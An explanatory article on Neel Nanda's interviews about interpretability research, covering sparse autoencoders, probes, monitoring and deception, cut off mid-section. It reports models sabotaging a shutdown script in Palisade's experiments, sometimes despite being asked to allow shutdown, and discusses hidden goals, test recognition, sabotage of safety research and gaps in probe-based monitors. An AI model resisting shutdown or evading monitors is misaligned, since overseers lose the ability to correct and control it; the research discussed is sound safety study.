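# Neel Nanda's podcast interviews on interpretability research at Google DeepMind

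## What are these interviews, and what did Nanda expect from interpretability in 2023?

Neel Nanda is an AI safety researcher who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Mechanistic interpretability uses the numbers inside a neural network to study how it produces its outputs. Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and spent the next year on internships in AI safety, according to the *About Me* page on his website. He then joined Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, where he worked on language models under Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. After some independent research, he moved to DeepMind in early 2023, expecting to be an individual researcher. The team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over "by accident", as he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-form podcast.

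Nanda has explained his work in seven long interviews. The earliest are from February 2023, when the Future of Life Institute released *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* (2023), the first part of a three-part conversation, and Daniel Filan released an episode of AXRP, a podcast on research into AI risk. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Neel Nanda* (2023), which runs to more than four hours, and The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* followed that year. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recorded two sessions with him in July 2025.

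| Date | Podcast and host | Nanda's post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Independent researcher |
| February 2023 | AXRP, Daniel Filan | Independent researcher, about to join DeepMind |
| June 2023 | Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe | Researcher at DeepMind |
| September 2023 | The Inside View, Michaël Trazzi | Research engineer at Google DeepMind |
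| December 2024 | Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe | Senior research scientist and team lead |
| September 2025, in two parts (recording: July) | 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin | Team lead |
| July 2026 | Google DeepMind's own podcast | Team lead |

The dates matter because Nanda's opinions changed. Filan recorded the AXRP episode before Nanda joined DeepMind, so it gives his views as an independent researcher. It is also the fullest record of what he expected at the start of 2023. In the 2025 interview, he discusses the same years from memory.

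### Parameters, activations and directions

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training sets some of the numbers in that chain, called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input are called activations. Researchers can print out all of these numbers, but Nanda told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows what they mean.

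A toy layer with two neurons is enough to show the other ideas that the interviews rely on. Suppose three facts about a piece of text feed into it, each of them 1 if true and 0 if false: F, the text is in French; C, it is about cooking; K, it contains computer code. The layer computes two numbers:

- first neuron = F − 0.5C − 0.5K
- second neuron = 0.87C − 0.87K

The multipliers are the parameters. The two results are the activations, which are the coordinates of a point on a plane. A French text is at (1, 0), a cooking text at (−0.5, 0.87), and a text with code at (−0.5, −0.87). Each concept has its own direction, an arrow from the origin to its point, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart.

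Here three concepts share two neurons. This is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. Neither neuron means much alone. The first neuron's value, for example, falls for both cooking and code. A concept's score is how far the point lies along that concept's arrow, calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A French text scores 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, and a network can discard negative scores. A French recipe lands at (0.5, 0.87) and scores only 0.5 for French, because the arrows interfere. A French recipe with code in it lands at (0, 0), the same point as a text with none of the three concepts, so later parts of the network can't distinguish the two. Such errors are rare if the concepts seldom appear together.

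A probe is a simple classifier for one chosen concept. A researcher collects texts labelled "French" and "not French", records the activations, and fits a line that separates the two groups. In the toy layer, a cut at 0.25 on the first neuron works for every combination of the three facts except all three at once. Probing is much older than mechanistic interpretability, and someone has to pick the concept and label the examples beforehand.

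Superposition was the obstacle that worried Nanda most in 2023. If every neuron carried one concept, a researcher could study a network neuron by neuron, but superposition removes that natural unit of study. The show notes of Machine Learning Street Talk list it among the biggest open problems he named. Nanda and many others later put their hopes in sparse autoencoders, a tool meant to undo superposition. Researchers now dispute how much superposition explains. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that architectural flaws and weak tools produced the tangled neurons in InceptionV1, the image network that had supplied the field's classic examples. Nanda publicly objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*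 (2026).

### The case he made in 2023

On AXRP, Nanda began by comparing interpretability to decompiling a program. A compiled program is a file of machine instructions that hardly anyone can read, and a reverse engineer works back from it to source code that a person can follow. A trained network is like the compiled file, because training adjusts its parameters until it performs well but produces no explanation of how it works. Nanda set a standard for understanding that he called "extremely high". He wanted to know which algorithms the network runs, what intermediate results they produce, and how those lead to the output. The core task was to understand a single finished network, even if that took a great deal of time.

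This assumes that readable source code exists to find. Nanda defended the assumption to The Inside View as a "bold hypothesis". Networks have no reason to be comprehensible to people, but training pushes them to learn algorithms. He was betting that the algorithms that fit most naturally into a stack of linear algebra make sense to humans.

Nanda wanted all this for the sake of safety. He expected computer programs to reach or exceed human level, and thought it would be hard to tell from their behaviour whether such a system was pursuing the goals its makers intended, had learned to deceive them, or had picked up a slightly wrong goal by accident. His example was Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and routinely betray each other. Researchers had trained a model to play it by exchanging messages with people, and in Nanda's opinion the model lied and manipulated successfully,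 whatever its developers said about its honesty. Someone who read only the messages would see reasonable proposals, but an explanation of why the model produced a given proposal would have to include the plan behind it.

Filan offered him two ways in which the research could pay off. It might serve to inspect a particular model before release, or it might improve the general science of deep learning, with benefits nobody could list in advance. Nanda found inspection somewhat more compelling, partly because he was unsure that better general science would reduce the danger and thought it might increase it. He then described a scale of usefulness:

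- At the bottom, researchers and less skilled staff spend two years on one system, trying as hard as they can to find signs of misalignment. He rated this "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful".
- Better would be the ability to take a system and form a reasonable idea within a day of whether it is deceptive.
- Beyond that, the inspection becomes an automated check, which other safety researchers can run to find out whether their own techniques work.
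- At the far end, measurements of a network's internals enter training itself, and training adjusts the parameters in response to them.

He said another benefit was that a lab might persuade its rivals to be careful if it could show them an early system that was subtly but demonstrably deceptive.

Later in the same interview, Nanda expressed doubts about the far end of this scale. If training rewards a network for passing an internal check, it may teach the network to defeat the check. He did not think any existing tool could withstand even a small amount of such training, and he called the idea "extremely scary and suspicious". The middle of the scale depended on automation that did not exist. He could hand little of his daily work to an ordinary computer program, let alone to a language model like GPT-3. His hope of fully reverse-engineering a frontier model depended on future AI systems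 doing most of the work. Those systems would be more capable than the ones available in 2023, though perhaps still below human level.

### A network that learned to add

Much of his confidence came from a result in a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, in which the count starts again from zero when it reaches the modulus, as on a clock face. They used a modulus of 113 and trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

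Nanda told AXRP that he spent a week and a half staring at the network's parameters before he saw what it had learned, and another week or two on refinements. The network represents each number as a rotation and adds two numbers by performing one rotation after the other. Because a full turn leads back to the start, the sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

The network uses five rotation speeds, or frequencies. At frequency k, the number a becomes a rotation by k × a/113 of a full turn. The five values of k in the main network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Other training runs produce different values, and the choice is more or less arbitrary. The algorithm is called "Fourier multiplication" because a Fourier transform picks out such frequencies from a repeating pattern.

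The ordinary sum of 100 and 50 is 150, so the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37. At frequency 14, the computation goes as follows.

1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of each rotation. For 100, the angle is 14 × 100/113 turns, which after removing whole turns leaves 140.2 degrees, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. For 50 the angle is 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940. A lookup table with 113 entries suffices, so the network never has to learn the sine function in general.
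2. It combines them through the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives −0.864 and −0.504, the cosine and sine of 210.3 degrees. The multiplications are the hard part, and the attention and neuron layers carry them out.
3. For every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, it rotates back by the angle belonging to c and takes the cosine of what remains. For c = 37 nothing remains, and the cosine is 1. Every other candidate leaves some rotation over and scores less.

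A single frequency doesn't reliably separate the correct answer, 37, from wrong ones. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost tying with 37. But at frequency 35 it scores −0.990, and its total over all five frequencies, weighted equally, is about 1.4, compared with 5 for 37. The waves reinforce each other at 37 and largely cancel elsewhere, and the network's answer is the number with the largest total.

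The paper is persuasive because of its tests. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, the error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%, because most of what they deleted was left over from memorisation. If the network uses this algorithm, only ten directions in the neurons' activations should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When they deleted those ten, the network performed worse than one that gives all 113 answers equal odds.

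Understanding the algorithm also helped the team detect a hidden ability, which bears on the last step of Nanda's scale. Because they knew which frequencies mattered, they could go back through training and measure how well the network would perform with those frequencies alone. This measure improved well before performance on unseen pairs jumped, so it detected the ability before any behavioural test did. Grokking turned out to be three overlapping processes. The network memorised the answers, gradually built the rotation algorithm alongside them, and finally shed the memorised answers, at which point performance on unseen pairs jumped.

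Nanda conceded to Filan that the measure had a weakness as a warning system. The team had to understand the finished algorithm before it could design the measure, and the measure gave no threshold at which the jump would come. From pass 8,000, his rough extrapolation put the jump at pass 11,000, and it came at 10,500. But the method needed data from the whole of training, including the part it was meant to predict.

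### Whether it could work on large models

Nanda told The Inside View that of all the algorithms researchers had found inside networks, this was the one "I'm most confident actually is there". His confidence is well founded because the task has an exact mathematical structure, a single circuit solves it, and the team could run every possible input. None of this holds for a language model, so the confidence does not transfer. Nanda and colleagues said much the same in their conclusion, adding that the analysis had taken a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and bigger circuits to solve much harder problems. Even in this simple case, 79 of the 512 neurons did not meet the paper's standard for being well described by a single frequency.

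The finding is narrow in other respects too. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up that Nanda mentored, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition and seeks a more general account covering related mathematical operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks without attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, learned the same task by an algorithm that does not use the trigonometric identities. So a full explanation of one network may not fit another that gives the same answers.

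Better evidence for large models came from induction heads, components that spot a repeated passage and continue it. Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic had found them in two-layer toy models and then in every transformer they examined, up to 13 billion parameters. This showed that a toy result could carry over to larger models, but only for one mechanism. On AXRP, Nanda counted three well-understood circuits in real language models, and he wanted at least twenty.

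Near the end of that interview, Filan asked whether there was anything he had failed to ask. Nanda suggested asking whether any of this was a reasonable thing to work on or was "ludicrously ambitious". His brief answer was that it seemed "completely doable", but his longer answer was much less certain. He thought critics' accusation of cherry-picking was legitimate, since the field's showcase results, including his own, were all neat and algorithmic. The evidence was entirely consistent with the methods failing completely beyond some level of difficulty, and he saw no easy way to rule that out.

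Nanda countered that he had been too pessimistic before. He had expected networks to be an inscrutable mess, but Olah's group found readable neurons in image models. He then doubted that the approach would carry over to language, but it did, at least in part. These successes are a reason to keep trying, but only a weak reason to expect success, because they could also occur before the field reached a threshold where the approach fails. Nanda seems to have held a similar view. He called the field a really good bet, said there was "a decent chance" that it was "completely doomed", and wanted other researchers to plan on the assumption that it was.

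He was more relaxed about model size, perhaps too much so. If a researcher could decode one neuron a day, a model with a million neurons would take some 2,700 years. Nanda called this a nice problem to have, because he thought that knowing how to do the job even in principle would be an enormous advance and that automation would have improved by the time it mattered. He also mentioned that complete decoding might not be necessary. It might be enough to find the circuits involved in deception, in a model's awareness of its own situation, or in its goals, which could be much easier.

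Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had once thought "maybe we can just understand everything important" inside AI models, while seeing a good chance of failure. He expressed both views in the 2023 transcript. According to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, he grew more pessimistic about this ambitious goal in mid-2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, his team announced that it had turned from reverse engineering to solving safety problems directly. Anthropic's interpretability team, the successor to the group in which he had learned the approach, reported a similar change of priorities in Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

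## What did he say about sparse autoencoders, and what changed his mind?

Two papers in 2023 seemed to offer a way around superposition. Hoagy Cunningham and others wrote one at MATS, and Trenton Bricken led the other at Anthropic. Both groups applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a technique already popular in neuroscience, to language model activations. Anthropic's group used a tiny one-layer model, but still found things Nanda would not have expected. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The SAE had found three separate directions for it, including one for Base64 that encodes ordinary text rather than gibberish.

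### How an SAE works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It relies on concepts having directions in those activations and on concepts being sparse, which means each one matters to only a small fraction of text. Nanda's example was the 80,000 Hours podcast, which a language model has learned about but which is irrelevant to almost all the text it processes. A direction picked at random would be a weak mixture of many concepts and would not be sparse in this way.

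The version that Nanda's team used, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out in full, works in three steps.

1. Encode. Let x be the list of n activations for one token, a word or piece of a word. The encoder computes Ex + b, which gives one score for each of M units, where M is much larger than n. E is a table of weights and b a list of offsets.
2. Keep few units active. Each unit has its own threshold. A score above the threshold stays as it is, and a score below it becomes zero. The result is a list f that consists mostly of zeros.
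3. Reconstruct. The decoder computes x̂ = Df + c. Each column of the table D is one unit's direction, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active units, each multiplied by its value in f, plus a fixed offset c.

Training adjusts E, b, the thresholds, D and c to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active units and λ is the penalty for each.

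In the toy layer with two neurons and three concepts, an SAE could have one unit for each of the three arrows, a threshold of 0.25 and no offsets. On a French text, only the French unit passes the threshold, so the reconstruction is exactly (1, 0) and the loss is λ.

SAEs are trained without labels, so researchers look at the texts that activate a unit and guess what those texts have in common. Their guesses are sometimes wrong. Nanda pointed out that the method contains a "very important and weird logical leap". Researchers want interpretable concepts but can't define interpretability mathematically, so they optimise for sparsity, which they can define, and hope that interpretable concepts come with it.

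### Gemma Scope and the hopes of 2024

Nanda later said that SAEs became "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024. The public mostly learned about them through Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude in which Anthropic had amplified the internal direction representing the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked for a spaghetti recipe, it listed the bridge among the ingredients.

Machine Learning Street Talk released its long interview with Nanda on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 7 December 2024. The show notes don't include a recording date. The chapter list covers the mathematics of SAEs, their "core challenges and solutions", the effects of making them larger, and the computing and storage they need. It shows which topics he discussed, but not how optimistic he was about SAEs.

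In *Gemma Scope*, an August 2024 paper on a large set of free SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Nanda and his co-authors called SAEs a promising approach. They wrote that if the approach succeeded, it could help researchers detect and fix hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. They also called SAEs "still an immature technique" and noted that researchers had no agreed way to measure an SAE's quality.

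The team built the set because most outside researchers couldn't afford to train SAEs themselves. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million units, and covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the largest. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. On 80,000 Hours, Nanda remembered the storage correctly but said the project had used about as much computing power as training GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues put it at "over 20%" of that, so he overstated it by a factor of up to five.

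### The elephant problem

Nanda's main example of what goes wrong uses two concepts, "starts with E" and "elephant". Suppose a text contains 100 words that start with E, and 10 of them are "elephant". A person would want one unit for each concept, so the E unit would be active 100 times and the elephant unit 10 times, for a total of 110 activations.

The SAE can lower its loss by making the elephant unit's direction the sum of the two original directions. That unit alone then reconstructs "elephant" perfectly, so the E unit can stay inactive on it. The E unit is now active 90 times and the elephant unit 10 times, 100 in all. The reconstruction is as good as before, so the loss falls by 10λ. Training therefore favours a unit that means "starts with E and is not the word elephant", which Nanda called a direction but not a concept. Someone using this unit to find E-words would miss the 10% that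 are "elephant".

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption and showed what causes it. They built artificial data from four known features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one could occur only together with another, absorption appeared, but the two features that were still independent were unaffected.

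Chanin and colleagues then found absorption in Gemma Scope. One unit seemed to track words that start with S but was inactive on "short", where a unit for the word "short" was active instead. The second unit pointed only about a fifth as much in the S direction as the main one, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of S information. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the unit's S component. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. This is a serious flaw for safety, because a unit that seems to track deception might be inactive on some kinds of deception, and researchers couldn't tell that from the examples on which it is active.

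A related problem, feature composition, arises when independent concepts often occur together. In the toy layer, a French recipe is represented at (0.5, 0.87). An SAE with a spare unit can align it with that point and incur a sparsity penalty of λ, whereas using separate units for French and cooking would incur 2λ.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, proposed a remedy. The method arranges an SAE's units in nested groups, like Russian dolls, and requires each group to reconstruct the activations without the units outside it. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups. The largest SAE in the main experiment had 65,536 units, and the smallest group inside it had 2,048.

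In the elephant example, suppose the small group contains only the E unit, the full SAE contains both units, and the two original directions have length 1 and are at right angles. On the word "elephant", the small group has an error of 1 if the E unit is active, because the elephant part is missing, and an error of 2 if it is inactive. Over ten elephants, absorption now adds 10 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by 10λ. Since λ has to be below 1 for any unit to be worth activating, absorption no longer lowers the total loss.

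With an average of 40 active units per token, the nested design had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately, explaining 70% of their variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the flaw came from the training objective and was not a fundamental limit of SAEs. Nanda agreed that it was "potentially surmountable". But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested design doesn't guarantee that the same useful units will appear when researchers repeat the training.

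### The harmful-prompt test

Nanda's collaborators had largely fixed absorption, so that problem alone would not have turned him away from SAEs. The larger question was whether SAEs help with a task that people outside the field care about. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the team's answer in the post *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*.

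The task was to detect from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, extra text meant to make the model comply, and these counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. Some harmless prompts were made to look dangerous, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful text contained. The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 examples with four jailbreaks, including a role-play as a television character. It then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, using two jailbreaks and two ways of disguising harmless prompts that were absent from the training data.

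The team expected SAE probes to do better than ordinary linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations and can fit accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE units should be less likely to do this, if those units represent real concepts.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
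| Probe on a single SAE unit | Much worse, could not fit the training data | Below the linear probe |
| Probe on about 20 SAE units | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The probe in the last row of the table could use everything the SAE had kept, but it still did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE must have discarded information that mattered on those prompts.

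One part of the project did favour SAEs. By looking at the SAE units that best separated the two groups, the researchers noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They corrected such accidental patterns before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues admitted that this correction "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs". But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which Nanda also co-authored, that simple methods without SAEs could spot such patterns about as well.

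Wiblin asked Nanda about this work on the 80,000 Hours podcast, having read that probes could detect "harmful intentions in an AI" 99.9% of the time. Nanda replied that this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. He then corrected the part about intentions, explaining that the probe detects that the user wants something harmful, not what the model intends.

The second half needs correcting too. The figure appears to be the linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, not the share of harmful prompts that a filter would catch. With 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, there are 100,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.999 means that 100 of them are in the wrong order. This could happen because one harmless prompt outscores every harmful one, in which case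 a filter could catch every harmful prompt with only one false alarm. It could also happen because one harmful prompt scores below 100 harmless ones, in which case the filter must either miss that prompt or raise 100 false alarms.

Nanda also cautioned that the jailbreaks used in the test were designed to overcome models' refusals, not to evade probes. People had spent years trying to break those refusals, but hardly anyone had yet had the chance to attack a probe.

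### Why he changed his mind

In a public exchange after the post, which Marks copied to the forum LessWrong, Nanda denied that he had made "such a drastic update" because of this one experiment. Several other attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks, such as making models forget things, had also failed. Flaws such as absorption and missing concepts kept appearing. The few successes seemed to him contrived or limited to discovery, and he thought it should not be so hard to find uses for SAEs if they were as good as people had hoped. He would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but a clear gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

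Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disagreed about what the experiment had tested. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a probe that copes better with unfamiliar data. That would also require classifiers to generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which he said may be false. Smith and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should do better. The objection is fair for the probes on one or 20 units, but weaker for the probe on the reconstruction, which could use any number of concepts.

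Later evidence also points to a problem with SAEs themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

By the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda thought SAEs were a fairly useful tool that had received too much of the field's attention. He said he had written the March post "slightly provocatively" to help shift that attention, and that people had misread it as a claim that SAEs don't work. Google also kept working on SAEs. In 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters.

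### Searching for what nobody has named

Nanda gave two main examples of SAEs doing well. The first was an auditing game in which Marks and others at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams of researchers to find it. In Nanda's retelling, most teams succeeded, and a team with access to an SAE won so quickly that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. But semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, turned out to be a good alternative in the same game. Marks has since taken this as a sign that tasks on which interpretability wins are rarer than he had thought.

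A simpler experiment that Nanda supervised at MATS had a similar outcome. The researchers trained a model to describe a secret word, such as "smile", without ever saying it. SAEs recovered the word a decent fraction of the time, but so did methods that don't use the model's internals.

His other example was generating hypotheses from text. Given newspaper headlines and a record of which ones people clicked on, researchers can use an SAE to suggest what the popular headlines have in common. Researchers already had established methods and measures for this problem, and Nanda said SAEs were better, faster and cheaper.

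In both cases, nobody knew beforehand what they were looking for. Nanda concluded that researchers should train a probe if they can name a concept and collect examples of it, as they can with harmful requests. If they can't, they need a method that can find things they didn't expect, such as SAEs. He wasn't sure which approach suits deception. He said a dataset of supposed lies might contain many honest mistakes, and that an SAE might reveal this.

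Some researchers think the main purpose of SAEs was always to find unknown concepts. Tom McGrath, in the discussion of the March post, called unsupervised learning, which works without labels, "the only way to actually learn something new". On this view, it matters little if probes beat SAEs at detecting a known concept. Nanda accepted that people who had only ever wanted discovery should be much happier with SAEs than he was, but he thought even they had focused too much on one technique.

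Marks proposed a use that fits neither side of the distinction, for cases where researchers can name a concept but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model that outputs what it believes and one that outputs what people want to hear may give identical answers on every example people can check, so no labels could train a probe to tell the two apart. Marks guessed that discovering unanticipated problems accounts for only about 35% of the value of interpretability and that cases like this one account for most of the rest. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that such cases would arise if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

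### Single neurons again

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that researchers had once expected each neuron to mean something and that "sadly, this is false", though he had said earlier in the interview that it is sometimes roughly true. In late 2026, two groups argued that it is true far more often than he had suggested. Cammarata estimated in an essay for Goodfire that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model each have one main job. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

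Both findings weaken the case for training an SAE before looking at the neurons, which need no extra training, but neither flatly contradicts him. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that represents one concept when positive and another when negative still counts as clean. Anthropic's result doesn't rule out that a neuron represents one concept in one text and a different concept in another.

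## What is pragmatic interpretability, and how is it meant to make AI safer?

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that by July 2025 his view of interpretability had moved from "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". Wiblin called the ambitious vision "probably dead" in his summary of the episode, but Nanda was less blunt. He said it "hasn't worked out very well" and that too many people were pursuing it, though he didn't want everyone to stop.

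The change needn't make the field less valuable. In an invented example, a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of a benefit worth 10. Nanda doubted that the expected value of joining the field had fallen much, but he now recommended a different kind of work, which his team later named pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers start from a safety problem, try whatever methods might solve it, and judge those methods by measurable results.

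### Three kinds of work

Nanda sorted interpretability research by risk and reward.

| Kind of work | Risk and reward | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied interpretability | Low | Solve a practical problem that exists today | Monitor a model cheaply for misuse |
| Model biology | Medium | Explain a model's higher-level properties | Find out whether a model has a hidden goal |
| Ambitious reverse engineering | High | Understand all or nearly all of what a network computes | Work out what every neuron does and how they fit together |

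Model biology is a response to the imprecision of interpretability tools. For example, researchers can find a direction that roughly corresponds to refusing a request. This is accurate enough to predict whether a model will refuse, but not for anything very exact, so Nanda wanted questions whose answers would hold despite some error. Model biology also allows "black box" methods, which ignore the model's internals. A researcher can question the model or read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer.

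Nanda thought interpretability would help a company most after it had built a model. During testing, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Interpretability might detect or suppress that recognition. Once the model is in use, probes can check for signs of sabotage or misuse. If the model does something alarming, the company has to find out why before it can decide how worried to be. Applied interpretability suits the monitoring, while model biology suits the tests and investigations. Nanda no longer expected reverse engineering to produce a test that could prove a model safe.

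All of these uses aim more at understanding models than at changing them. Nanda chose that emphasis deliberately, because developers have many ways to change a model's behaviour but few ways to understand it. If a probe showed that someone was using a model to make a bioweapon, he would rather turn the model off than subtract the "bioweapons" direction and hope it worked.

### A cheap probe in front of an expensive monitor

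A monitor that checks every request must be cheap. Nanda pointed out that if a safeguard doubled the cost of running Gemini, Google's main model, Google would need twice the budget for it. A second language model might make a good monitor, but it is expensive. He suggested running a probe on every request and sending only the most suspicious 1% to the second model, which he said would cut the cost of monitoring to about a hundredth.

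That figure leaves out the cost of the probe. If the expensive monitor costs C per request and the probe costs p, the average cost falls from C to p + 0.01C.

| Probe's cost, as a share of the monitor's | Average cost per request | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% of C | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 1.1% of C | 91 times |
| 1% | 2% of C | 50 times |
| 10% | 11% of C | 9 times |

A simple linear probe should rank near the top of this table. It only multiplies and adds activations the model has already computed, whereas a second language model has to process the whole exchange itself.

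The arrangement can also miss things that the expensive monitor would have caught. Suppose a million requests include ten attempts at sabotage, and the probe sends 10,000 of the requests to the monitor. If only eight of the attempts are among them, even a perfect monitor will catch at most eight. The company could send 2% of requests instead of 1%, at roughly twice the cost.

### Why no method can rule out deception

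About two months before the interview, Nanda published an article titled "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI" in a personal capacity. He told 80,000 Hours that he was trying to correct the misconception that researchers could trust a neural network once they had interpreted it.

Nanda's main argument is that researchers will always leave part of a model unexplained, and any deception could be in that part. Even a simple answer draws on many small rules of thumb. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model may look up the fact, but it may also favour "basketball" because the word often follows "Jordan" or because it is a common sport. Researchers also lack a reliable standard to check their methods against, since they often can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. And a method that finds deception in one generation of models may fail on the next. Nanda expected models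 to keep representing concepts as directions, but he wouldn't have been surprised if reasoning models represented deception differently from ordinary ones.

Successful experiments can mislead too. Researchers in David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to the tower by way of Rome. They seemed to have replaced one fact with another. But when later researchers mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered "Rome". The edit had apparently added a very strong new fact without removing the old one. This matters for safety because a developer who thinks they have deleted dangerous knowledge from a model may only have masked it.

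Nanda didn't think any other field of safety could do better, and compared the demand for a guarantee to asking for proof that a particular person will never betray you. He still thought that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful" as one of several safeguards. Combining safeguards helps more when they fail in different cases. If two checks each miss 30 of 100 deceptive models, about nine models get past both when the failures are unrelated, but all 30 do when both checks miss the same models. Since probes use different evidence from checks that read a model's text, this is a good reason to add them.

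Wiblin raised the problem that if AI systems start to improve themselves, each new model may differ so much from the last that interpretability never catches up. Nanda replied that AI could also speed up interpretability research. He expected computing power to become the bottleneck, and this research needs relatively little of it. But he conceded that misaligned systems might sabotage the safety research they were doing, and that this would be easier in fields like interpretability, where assessing results depends partly on human judgement.

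### Did Gemini resist shutdown to save itself?

Nanda's main example of model biology was an investigation by Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a researcher on his team. It began with a demonstration by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a model works through easy maths problems in a computer terminal. Partway through, the model receives a warning that the machine will shut down when the model asks for the next problem. The model can find and edit the shutdown script.

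In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt asked the models to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the script in seven runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in one, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models always complied with that request in these first tests.

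Philosophers and AI researchers had long predicted that capable systems would try to preserve themselves, and Nanda thought this might be a real case. His manager thought it was boring. Rajamanoharan began with the simplest method, reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought. Gemini reasoned that it had been told to finish the problems and couldn't do so if the machine shut down. Sometimes it considered whether the shutdown script was the real puzzle, since the maths was so easy. Rajamanoharan hypothesised that Gemini was confused about which instruction mattered more. Nanda compared this to a coding agent postponing its computer's overnight update for half an hour to finish its work.

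Rajamanoharan then changed the prompts to test the idea:

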